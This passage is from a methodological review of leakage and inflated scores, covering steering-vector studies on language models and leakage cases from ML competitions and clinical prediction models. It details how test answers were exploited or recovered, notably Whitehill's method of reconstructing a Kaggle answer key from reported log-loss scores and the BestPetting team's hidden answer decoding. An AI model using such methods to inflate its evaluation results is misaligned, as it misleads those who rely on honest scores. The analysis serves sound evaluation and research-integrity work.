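Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Each contrast pair keeps the setting and behaviour the same and changes only a detail such as the person's role. While building the vectors, they always gave the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. For every two labels, they averaged the difference in activations over up to 2,048 contrast pairs. They tested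 four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on settings and behaviours separate from those used to build the vectors.

The vector can carry information about the answer letters even though neither prompt in a pair contains an answer. By the end of the prompt, the model has read the options and may be about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer, so the difference between the two activations can include a difference between C and A.

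Reassigning the letters separates the two possibilities. One of the five new assignments is:

| Letter | When building the vector | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | normal |
| B | normal | expected |
| C | expected | taboo |

Take a vector built to move the model from "taboo" to "expected". If it follows the meaning, it should now raise B, the new letter for "expected", relative to C. If it follows the old letters, it should raise C relative to A. Gao and colleagues call the first change the semantic-label effect and the second the extraction-index effect. Writing $\Delta s$ for the change that steering makes to a letter's log-probability,

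$$\text{semantic-label effect} = \Delta s(B) - \Delta s(C)$$

$$\text{extraction-index effect} = \Delta s(C) - \Delta s(A)$$

For this assignment, the extraction-index effect was 3.07 and the semantic-label effect was −0.97, averaged over the four models and all three pairs of labels after subtracting the effect of random vectors. These are natural logarithms, so steering multiplied the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by about 22. It multiplied the odds of the intended meaning against its opposite by 0.38, pushing the model away from the intended meaning. With the original letters, the two effects are the same by definition, and their value was 4.63.

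A rough calculation can divide that original gain between letters and meaning. Suppose the vector contains a letter push of size $a$ and a meaning push of size $b$, and that each raises one option by half its size, lowers another by the same amount and leaves the third alone. With the letters rotated as in the table, each push works against the other by half its size:

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}b = 3.07, \qquad b - \tfrac{1}{2}a = -0.97$$

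The solution is $a \approx 3.4$ and $b \approx 0.8$. Doing the same for the other four assignments and averaging gives about 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning. These averages add up to 4.6, which matches the gain under the original letters. On these assumptions, nearly four fifths of the gain came from the letters.

Gao and colleagues then averaged the vectors made under all six assignments, so that the letters should largely cancel. After they rescaled this balanced vector to the original's length, its gain under the original letters was 1.26, close to the estimated 1.0 for meaning. When the model had to write the labels out as words, the balanced vector had a gain of 3.91, compared with 2.85 for the original. It followed meaning more than letters in three of the four models, and letters slightly more than meaning in Mistral.

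They also tested whether the effect depends on an option's letter or on the line where it appears. They varied the order of the lines and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect followed a letter's place in the alphabet more than its line, and it partly carried over from C to Z and to 3. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was an exception to the main finding, because its vectors followed meaning more than letters in this experiment.

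### The part of the vector that changes the letter

To locate the letter effect within the vector, Gao and colleagues computed which changes to the activation would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another. They did this for many training prompts and kept between 4 and 16 main directions per model. They then split each steering vector into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them.

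The steering vector's component along those directions contains 15.4% of its squared norm, so it is about 39% as long as the whole vector. This component alone produced 96.3% of the extraction-index effect, and the remainder alone produced 1.0%. A random vector in the span of the same directions had a much smaller effect, so the result depends on where the steering vector points within that span.

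As expected, directions chosen for their effect on letters explain the letter effect. The remainder is more informative because it contains most of the vector and might have contained the meaning. Its semantic-label effect was only 0.006 on a probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, so removing the letter part didn't produce a vector that controls the model's judgement.

A vector can push towards a label without being nearly parallel to the label's output direction. Yuan and Vlachos assume that the two are closely aligned when they argue that steering amounts to a constant logit shift, but they didn't measure the angle. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) measured it for vectors that change which software tool a model calls. These vectors clearly overlapped with the difference between the tools' output directions but mostly pointed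 elsewhere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in one model and 0.24 in another, compared with 0.013 for random vectors.

### A dataset where meaning won

Gao and colleagues repeated the letter reassignment with other methods and datasets. Averaged over three models, an adaptation of inference-time intervention followed letters more than meaning under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues left out a fourth model because the intervention hadn't worked on it even with the original letters. On MNLI, the average over four models also favoured letters under all five assignments, though Qwen again favoured meaning.

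Social Chemistry 101, which rates actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. The semantic-label effect was positive under all five new assignments and always larger than the extraction-index effect. A vector built from lettered answers can therefore control something closer to the intended judgement.

The dataset may not explain the difference. For Social Chemistry 101, they steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the network, but for NormBank they steered about three quarters of the way through. When they varied the depth on NormBank with vectors of equal length, meaning was slightly ahead at the middle and letters were ahead at each of the three later depths. The strength, prompts and pairing of examples also differed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

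Layer depth may also explain an apparent conflict with Panickssery and colleagues, who could separate activations by answer letter in early layers but by behaviour only in later ones. Their prompts ended with an answer letter, so the model had just read it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the model had not yet written the letter, and the information that determined its choice appeared later in the network.

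### Rebuilding a vector from flipped pairs

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether a steering vector is more effective than other directions that disturb the model equally. Their main experiment used 128 contrast pairs designed to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this step, a direction could appear more effective only because it disturbed the model more.

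The experiment compared the real vector with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The first kind, the usual control, was random directions. The second, a stricter control, was random directions within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The third was vectors rebuilt from the same pairs as the real one, except that a coin toss decided whether to swap each pair's positive and negative members. The real vector raised the score, a difference in logits between the two answers, by 4.23.

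| Comparison directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number with a larger effect than the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt from flipped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector's average effect was clearly larger than that of the random directions. Against the flipped ones, its p-value was 5/321 (0.016), which missed the 0.01 threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Their full test also required the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 test items to beat the controls, to check that the vector didn't work for some items at the expense of others. The vector failed this requirement against all three kinds of control.

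The flipped directions are such strong competitors because a quarter of them have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector, as the last column shows. On average, swapping pairs at random removes whatever the positive members have in common, but a single rebuilt vector can retain a lot of it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 128 pairs have the same difference $d$, and the coin flips leave 66 pairs unchanged and swap 62. The average is then $\frac{4}{128}d$, which is very short but points in the same direction as the original vector, so scaling it up to match the strength of the other directions restores its full effect. If 66 pairs had been swapped instead, the average would point in the opposite direction, and only an even split would remove the shared difference.

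For real pairs, write $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $u$ for the direction of the original average. The part of a rebuilt vector that lies along $u$ has a typical size of $\operatorname{rms}(d_i^{T}u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and its total length is about $\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the first by the second removes the number of pairs $n$, which leaves the diagnostic that Luo and colleagues call $A$:

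$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i^{T}u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

$A$ approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between the rebuilt and original vectors, and is close to 1 when the pairs all differ in nearly the same direction. $A$ was 0.606 in the main experiment, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Because $n$ cancels, collecting more pairs doesn't by itself solve the problem.

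This probably also explains Yuan and Vlachos's shuffled-label result. Their two groups differed in the output label, so a small imbalance left after shuffling would still give a vector along the label direction, and they scaled that vector back to full length. Another shuffle might have produced a vector pointing towards "entailment", which would have recovered nothing. They seem to report the result from a single vector, so it is unclear how often each outcome occurs.

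When a control direction resembles the vector it is meant to be compared with, the real vector looks less special. Luo and colleagues call this resemblance "alignment leakage". It differs from label leakage because no information about a test item's correct answer reaches the method.

### What the flipped comparison can show

Within the flipped family, a direction's effect rose with its cosine to the real vector (rank correlation 0.94). All four directions that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8. Across all 960 directions, those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Many different directions would therefore pass for a good anti-sycophancy vector if a researcher compared them only with random ones. Luo and colleagues observed this pattern after the fact, for one behaviour at one layer of one model.

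The exact reverse of the vector changed the score by −3.90, so the vector's direction clearly matters, even though it narrowly failed the comparison with flipped directions. The overlap makes it harder for the real vector to stand out, but the statistical test is still valid if, under the hypothesis of no real effect, it makes no difference which member of each pair counts as positive.

A success would also have been ambiguous. In the pairs used to build the vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes". A vector that only pushes the model towards "No" would be consistent across pairs and could beat flipped versions of itself. The comparison tests whether the positive and negative sides differ consistently, but it doesn't show whether they differ in truthfulness or in their first word.

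In another experiment that tests this question more directly, they wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models, each with two ways of scoring. In all four cases steering raised the score when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered the score when the user was right. Either a habit of disagreeing with the user or a preference for "No" would produce this pattern. As in Cross-Rule Transfer, the informative items are those where the vector favours an incorrect answer.

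The result was better for one model when three people rated the models' free-text answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and did no worse when the user was right. Qwen3-14B improved by less than 2 points, which could be chance.

A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the full SteerCheck test in both Qwen and DeepSeek. For that experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped exactly half of the pairs in every block of 16, which cancels the part that all pairs share, so this comparison differs from the one that the anti-sycophancy vector failed.

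### How far the results generalise

All three studies indicate that a higher score under the conditions used to build a vector doesn't identify what the vector controls. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence on label bias because they kept the vector and test items fixed and changed only the answer labels. Yuan and Vlachos found a large effect, but their figures contain unresolved inconsistencies. Luo and colleagues didn't set out to separate an answer's label from its content.

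All three experiments also tied the desired property to one way of answering. Success always meant "contradiction", "expected" was always C, and the less sycophantic answer always began with "No". The experiments therefore show how far a vector can follow a label when nothing in its construction separates that label from the desired property, but not how many published vectors have this problem.

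Gao and colleagues' tests of published CAA vectors are more reassuring. The hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their original effect when the letters A and B were swapped in the test questions, so their effects didn't depend mainly on the letter. But results on multiple-choice questions didn't always match those on open-ended answers. The refusal vector greatly increased the model's preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended answers but showed no gain on multiple-choice questions. The two tests used different steering strengths and scales, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.

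Steering can also make a model favor one answer when that answer is not a letter. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, tried to reduce stereotyping in Qwen2.5-7B by removing a direction from its activations. They used BBQ, a test in which the right answer is "unknown" for questions the text doesn't settle. Steering improved the score on those questions in all 11 categories. But on 1,500 questions with a definite answer, it made the model switch to "unknown", a wrong answer, 20.8% of the time. Part of the apparent reduction in bias therefore came from the model answering less often. Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no such shift, so the problem depends on the model as well as the method.

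Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran the flipped-pair control much more widely, on four models and seven behaviours, for 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength. CAA changed the probability of the targeted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the flipped vectors averaged close to zero. The flipped average hides the effects of individual vectors, because those that resemble the original cancel out those that resemble its reverse. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the flipped vectors in 79 of the 109 cases and that of random vectors in 105. The share of cases in which it exceeded the flipped percentile ranged from 53% in Llama 3.1 to 96% in Llama 2. The flipped percentiles are imprecise because each case had only 20 flipped vectors, but CAA again looked less distinctive against flipped vectors than against random ones.

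Raj's experiment also helps show how much choosing settings by score inflates the gain, which the published CAA results leave open. He chose the layer and strength on validation questions, with a limit on how much general ability the model could lose, and then fixed them. The average change was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on new questions from the same sources, so inflation from this search was negligible, though this doesn't rule out a label bias. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) further investigates what vectors built from right and wrong answers represent.

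## Leakage cases from machine learning competitions

Machine learning competitions have produced many cases in which an inflated score was traced to leaked test answers. None of the steering papers discussed so far reports such a case. In a competition, the organiser publishes training data with answers and test data without them, then ranks entrants by their predictions for the test data. Prizes and prestige encourage entrants to exploit anything that raises their score. Many people also study the same data, so they find leaks that might go unnoticed in a research project.

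### Patient numbers that revealed cancer

The KDD Cup is an annual data mining competition. Siemens organised the 2008 contest, which asked entrants to detect breast cancer from mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images, of which 623 were cancerous. The software described each spot by its position and 117 numerical features, which Siemens did not explain.

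Each patient also had an identification number, which should have had nothing to do with her health. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, plotted the spots against this number and found that the patients fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates.

| Patient identifier | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
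| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The test data had the same pattern, so scoring on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to include more cancer cases.

The identifier affected the competition's two tasks very differently. In the first, entrants ranked the spots from most to least suspicious. The score was the area under a curve of the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image, counted only between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms. Because that interval is 0.1 wide, a perfect score is 0.1, and ten times the score is the average share of cancer patients found. In the team's own tests, adding the identifier range to a linear classifier raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, or from about 83% of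 cancer patients found to 88%. The other refinements the team kept together added the same amount again, bringing the score to 0.0930. The team won with 0.0933 on the official test. The runner-up scored 0.089, so the winning margin was slightly smaller than the gain from the identifier.

The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. When the team ranked patients without the identifier, the first cancer patient usually appeared in about the first 200 positions. With the identifier, they could put everyone from the highest range first, and the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100. They submitted 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. The leak added five percentage points to the result on the first task and made the result on the second about five times as large, because the second task rewarded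 certainty about a whole group of patients.

Deleting the identifier would not have solved the problem. If the ranges reflected different sources, the images might also differ, for example in average brightness. To check this, Perlich and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the 117 features which range a spot came from. They used only harmless spots, since the cancerous ones would have revealed the range. The classifier identified the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75.

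Cancer patients have harmless spots too, and these might look different from the spots of healthy patients, but such a difference can't explain the test's result. Suppose the classifier correctly separated every harmless spot from the cancer patients in the lowest range and did no better than chance on the rest. If patients have similar numbers of spots, its AUROC would be about $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, well below 0.865. The features must have contained information about the source, and any classifier trained on them could use it to estimate how common cancer was. As Perlich and colleagues concluded, the scores of all entrants were probably too high, including those who had never looked at the identifiers.

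In a longer account of the competition, *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) add that using the identifier can be legitimate. If the ranges had corresponded to regions where cancer is more or less common, a hospital could have used a new patient's region in the same way. Here the range seems to have depended on how the organisers collected cancer cases, so a hospital would learn nothing from it about a new patient.

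The closest parallel in steering is a contrast set whose positive and negative texts come from different sources, as in AxBench's training texts, where GPT-4o-mini wrote only the positive ones. Removing one obvious sign of authorship, such as a favourite phrase, could leave many others. The KDD team could test for differences between sources because all four ranges contained harmless spots, and all but the highest also contained cancerous ones. This kind of comparison within one label isn't possible with AxBench's training texts, because the author always differs with the label.

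### A deleted diagnosis that left a gap

The same team won another medical competition in 2008, the INFORMS Data Mining Contest. Entrants had to identify which hospital records had contained a diagnosis of hospital-acquired pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes and left everything else unchanged. Each record had up to four diagnosis codes and an indicator of whether it concerned a medical condition or something else, such as a bill. If pneumonia had been the only diagnosis, the record now had no codes but was still marked as medical. Every test record of this kind was a pneumonia case.

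Rosset and colleagues estimate that this clue alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's complete entry at 0.83. Their winning entry, which included a feature built from the clue, scored 0.88. They also reached 0.88 without that feature, apparently because software that automatically summarised the linked hospital tables had picked up the leak in another way. A team could therefore have benefited from the leak without knowing about it.

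One warning sign was a large jump in the score after a minor change. A logistic regression scored 0.80 when the team treated the number of diagnosis codes as an ordinary quantity, and 0.88 when they treated each number as a separate category. In the first version, the estimated risk could only rise or fall steadily with the number of codes. The second could give a high risk to records with no codes, which makes little medical sense, so the improvement should have prompted a search for its cause.

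Removing answers from the texts used to build a steering vector can fail in a similar way. Gao and colleagues built their vectors from prompts that stopped before the answer, yet the vectors still pushed strongly towards particular answer letters. Like the team's software, a probe or an average difference picks up whatever separates the two groups, and the researcher may never learn what that was.

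### Recorded answers for some of the pets

In 2019, a Kaggle competition asked entrants to predict how quickly pets would be adopted from their profiles on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal welfare site. A team called BestPetting won the top prize of $10,000. According to DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy*, the team had copied the adoption results of test animals from the website and encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row. The winning program decoded them and used them in place of some of its own predictions. The cheating was revealed in January 2020.

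Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth while still in high school, discovered the cheating when he volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning programs. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the team hid the decoding in layers of functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict". The rules required an open licence but let teams keep their code private, and Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require entrants to publish it.

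Vice reports that the team scored 0.912 out of 1, would have scored about 0.43 without the cheat, and inserted answers for one pet in ten. These figures are hard to reconcile. By the earlier formula for partly answered test sets, correct answers for a tenth of the pets would raise the score from 0.43 to only about 0.48. The formula assumes that the score works like a percentage of correct predictions. A score that penalises large errors more heavily could rise further if the team corrected its worst predictions, but an increase to 0.912 would still be surprising.

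The site's founder, Andy Koh, wrote that the team had used only some of the answers "so as to keep their final score 'realistic'". A near-perfect score doesn't fit this description, so 0.912 is probably the least reliable of the three figures. The evidence of leakage doesn't depend on these figures, because Koh's statement and both accounts agree that the team used recorded answers for some of the test pets, and Kaggle disqualified it.

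The BestPetting case resembles a per-item intervention on part of a test set. In steering research, this could happen by accident, for example if a program stored one vector per question and loaded some vectors built from the scored answers. The overall gain might then look modest and believable. New questions would have no stored answers, so testing on them would expose the mistake, just as new pets exposed BestPetting.

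### Test answers recovered from the scores

Whitehill could work out the test answers from the scores Kaggle reported. Entrants in the 2017 competition had to sort cervical scans into three classes. They could submit predictions for the 512 test images up to five times a day, and Kaggle reported the log-loss each time. The log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the right class, averaged over all the images.

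Whitehill's small example has two images and three classes. The entrant gives the first two classes probabilities of $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-1}$ for the first image, and $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-4}$ for the second. The third class gets the remaining probability each time. The score then depends on the right answers as follows.

| | Second image: class 1 | Second image: class 2 | Second image: class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
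| First image: class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First image: class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First image: class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores are different, so a reported score of 3.00 means the first image belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2.

For the real test, Whitehill worked through the images in small batches. For images he had already worked out, he gave the correct class a probability close to one, which added almost nothing to the loss. He gave each class a probability of one third for images he had not reached, so each of these added the same known amount whatever its class. Subtracting these contributions left the loss from the current batch. A batch of six images had $3^6 = 729$ possible combinations of classes, and a computer could check which one matched that loss. Because scores have a limited number of decimal places, he had to choose probabilities for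 the batch that kept the 729 results distinguishable, and he never found suitable ones for seven images at once.

After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a log-loss of 0.00000. He ranked fourth of 848, tied with several others, without having downloaded the images. Kaggle used a larger test set for the final ranking. The original images made up about a quarter of it, and Whitehill had no information about the rest. He fell to 225th, still ahead of nearly three quarters of the field.

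The answer key contained $512 \times \log_2 3 \approx 811$ bits, so each round revealed about 8.3 bits on average. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who picked the best of 320 steering settings used at most 8.3 bits in the entire search. The researcher and Whitehill both took information from test scores, but the researcher used it only to choose the best setting, while Whitehill designed each submission to reveal as much of the answer key as possible.

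This attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know which items are scored. Whitehill simulated a case where the scores covered an unknown quarter of 2,048 items. He recovered 93.6% of the answers when the scores had five decimal places and 38.8% when they had one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. His earlier paper, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), showed that AUROC scores, like log-loss scores, can reveal test labels, which it calls a "dynamic" form of leakage.

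A steering researcher is unlikely to do any of this deliberately, but an automated search that adjusts a vector after every test score could encode many of the test answers in the vector over thousands of steps. A score based on average probabilities would give the search more detailed information than a count of correct answers.

### Clues left by data preparation

Leaks can also arise from routine steps that don't seem to use the answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes several such leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle competitions. All but one of the researchers worked at Kaggle when they wrote the paper, and the other had worked there during the research.

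Two leaks affected a competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could tell the classes apart by the files' creation times. The organisers had also tried to give the artificial signals the same average and spread as the real background, but their program computed the signals with 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit numbers. The coarser rounding changed the average and spread slightly, but enough to separate the classes.

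In a competition on advertising fraud, the organisers accidentally sorted the data so that, among events with the same timestamp, those with positive labels came after those with negative labels. Another leak occurred in a competition where entrants ranked the running times of AI models in five datasets. The organisers had shuffled two of the datasets with the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" order. Teams improved their scores by using the order of one dataset for the other.

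Sort order was still a problem in June 2026. Zindi, another competition platform, hosted a contest to identify aquaculture ponds. The training file listed 570 negative examples followed by 393 positive ones. In *Critical Data Leakage*, a post on the competition's forum, the participant BigZ (2026) argued that the test file was sorted the same way. If so, anyone could get a perfect score by giving later rows higher predictions and switching from "no pond" to "pond" after row 515.

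BigZ supported this with a check that used no test answers. For each feature, BigZ calculated its correlation with the label in the training file and with the row number in the test file. Across features, these two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.911. If the test rows had been in random order, the second set would have been mostly noise. BigZ called this proof, but sorting the rows by something related to the label, such as region, could produce a similar pattern. However, BigZ also reported a perfect score on the leaderboard, and another participant reproduced the finding. Several people asked the organisers to shuffle the test file and rescore the entries, but the forum thread, which runs to 17 June, has no reply from them.

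In other cases, contestants found information about the test data outside the competition. During an earthquake prediction challenge, a few teams found a research paper containing a graph and summary statistics of the test data, and used it to their advantage. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a contest on predicting buildings' energy use in which contestants discovered that one site's supposedly private data was available online. The organisers removed that site from the final test.

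Not all of these leaks could affect a steering experiment. A model's input doesn't include row numbers or timestamps, so the order of items can't influence a shared vector unless it affects the prompt, for example because the right option always comes first. Numerical precision is a more realistic concern for probes. If a researcher saved activations for true statements in one run and for false statements in another, with different precision, a probe might learn to distinguish the runs, and its accuracy would be too high even on held-out statements. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations would probably do little, because rounding differences need not affect the model's answers.

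### Why repeated use of leaderboards did little harm

Competitions also provide evidence that reusing test data is less harmful than one might expect. Kaggle usually splits its test set into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, often after each of many submissions, while the private part decides the final ranking. If those submissions had overfitted the public part, many leaders should have fallen sharply when the private scores appeared.

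Sculley and colleagues write that the research on this question deeply surprised them. A study led by Rebecca Roelofs found that public scores on Kaggle predicted the private ranking very well, even though thousands of teams competed on the same data. Benjamin Recht and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on new images and on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Mania and colleagues measured the similarity between models, and that similarity may help explain both results.

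This is reassuring for a steering researcher who compares a modest number of settings on a large test set. It doesn't excuse leaked answers, because ordinary leaderboard use reveals only overall scores, while a per-item vector can supply the answers without any search. Whitehill's attack shows that someone who deliberately exploits the overall scores can recover every answer from them too.

Agreement between public and private scores also can't reveal a leak that affects both. The identifier ranges in the KDD Cup predicted cancer equally well in the training and test data, so dividing the test patients into two parts would have given two similarly inflated scores. The studies that Sculley and colleagues cite are about how models rank. The ranking can stay the same when every score is too high, but a steering paper usually reports the size of a gain over the unsteered model. If the researcher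 tuned only the steered version on the test items, that gain includes all of the inflation.

Small test sets need particular care. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that, by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Picking the best of 10,000 fixed entries uses at most 13.3 bits, for which Russo and Zou's limit on the average inflation is

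$$0.59\sqrt{\frac{13.3}{100}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 percentage points. The real effect was probably much smaller because many entries would have been alike. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't cover entrants who changed their methods in response to earlier scores, which can leak more information. Some steering test sets are smaller still, with only 50 questions for each behaviour.

Sculley and colleagues, whose employer runs competitions, conclude that competitions should be the standard for evaluating AI, partly because thousands of teams find leaks quickly. But BestPetting's cheat lasted nine months. Their examples of better competition designs are more persuasive. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before anyone had determined them in a laboratory, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. The Konwinski Prize freezes submitted AI models for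 three months and then tests them on software problems reported during that time.

These designs would have stopped BestPetting and Whitehill, because the answers didn't exist yet. They wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leak in the radio telescope competition. If the organisers had used the same program to generate new artificial signals after the deadline, the rounding error would have revealed those too.

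### How often this happens

Case reports can't show how common leakage is. Perlich and colleagues also mention leaks in the KDD Cups of 2000 and 2007, and Sculley and colleagues write that each competition "has more ways to go wrong than to go right", but neither group counts the competitions that had no leak. Even a complete list of known cases would omit leaks that nobody noticed. Rosset and colleagues say they aren't certain they found every leak in the two competitions they won.

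The known cases may also be unusual, because a leak that produces a perfect score attracts attention, while one that adds two points can easily be mistaken for a real improvement. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) examined code from two Kaggle competitions and found that competitors often used the test inputs when preparing their data, even though they couldn't see the labels. This suggests minor forms of leakage are widespread, but in Sharma's experiments one common form, rescaling with test inputs, was nearly harmless.

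Steering researchers have less reason than competitors to look for leaks to exploit, but they usually hold the test answers themselves, and far fewer people examine their data. These differences have opposing effects, so competition cases don't show whether leakage is more or less common in steering research than in competitions. Estimating its frequency would require choosing a set of studies in advance and checking all of them, including those with unremarkable results.

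## Leakage in clinical prediction models

Clinical prediction models use a patient's records to estimate whether she has a disease or will develop one. Researchers have systematically checked how often one kind of leak occurs in this field, which they haven't done for the competition cases. Other well-documented leaks can occur even when training and test patients are split correctly, because medical records describe what doctors did as well as the patients' condition, and doctors often act because they already suspect the disease.

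### How often researchers find leakage

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 papers that each found errors in how a field used machine learning. Together, the papers cover 17 fields and identify 329 affected studies. The 2023 journal version gives a lower count of at least 294, as Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) note in *Label leakage unmasked*.

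Eleven of the 20 papers also state how many studies they examined. Together, these 11 found problems in 297 of 487 studies, or 61%. The share ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 62 in radiology. These figures don't estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the survey includes only papers that had found problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four arise when researchers don't keep training and test data apart: they have no separate test set, prepare the data using both sets, select input variables using both sets, or leave duplicates of the same case in both. The fifth is using illegitimate inputs. The other three concern test cases that don't suit the scientific claim, because they predate the training cases, depend on them (two scans of one patient, for example), or come from the wrong population. Most of the clinical cases below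 involve illegitimate inputs.

They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression contained leakage, and the advantage largely disappeared without it. Reading the papers did not reveal any of these errors, so a survey based on reading alone will miss some leaks.

### Diagnosis codes written after discharge

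In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a leak that readers can usually spot. Hospitals record diagnoses for billing as ICD (International Classification of Diseases) codes, which they finalise only after the patient has gone home or died. A model therefore can't use a stay's codes to predict, during that stay, whether the patient will survive it.

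In November 2024, researchers searched Google Scholar for prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, two public databases of hospital records. They sorted the results by citations per year, to avoid favouring older papers, and took the first 50 modelling studies for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs.

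To measure how much the codes can reveal, Ramadan and colleagues trained three standard models on the codes alone. They used 422,534 stays from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, with no patient in both the training and test sets. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two models reached 0.971 and 0.973. These scores were higher than those of published models that used far more information about the same patients.

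The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A less obvious code, for superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in another model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor injuries when a patient is otherwise stable. This is a guess, because the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

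The 0.976 measures how well the codes predict by themselves, not how much they inflated the 37 published results. Some codes describe conditions such as diabetes, which doctors often know about on admission. A study that relied mainly on such codes might perform nearly as well if it took them from earlier stays instead. Ramadan and colleagues didn't rerun any of the studies. They also looked for only one kind of leak, so the other 55 studies may have other kinds.

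The review covers only MIMIC because its documentation makes clear when the codes are created. The documentation for both versions also includes a warning against using a stay's codes to predict what happens during that stay. Outsiders can rarely check when codes are created in a private hospital database. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private databases, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this. Their 40% is best read as an estimate for frequently cited MIMIC studies.

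### Treatment that reveals the diagnosis

Ye and colleagues developed the model mentioned earlier, which predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, partly from drugs for the condition. It had an AUROC of 0.870 on patients from the following year. According to UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson that uses the case as an exercise, the model had 80 inputs, and Ye and colleagues reported deploying it in Maine.

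*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) reports that five of the six top-ranked inputs in the appendix to Ye and colleagues' article were common blood-pressure drugs. In the article itself, Ye and colleagues discussed inputs such as chronic diseases and mental illness, which were not near the top of the ranking.

The drugs suggest that the model was partly identifying people who already had high blood pressure but no recorded diagnosis yet. Such predictions are of little use to a doctor, who can infer the condition from the prescription. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure, so a prescription doesn't always mean an unrecorded diagnosis of high blood pressure.

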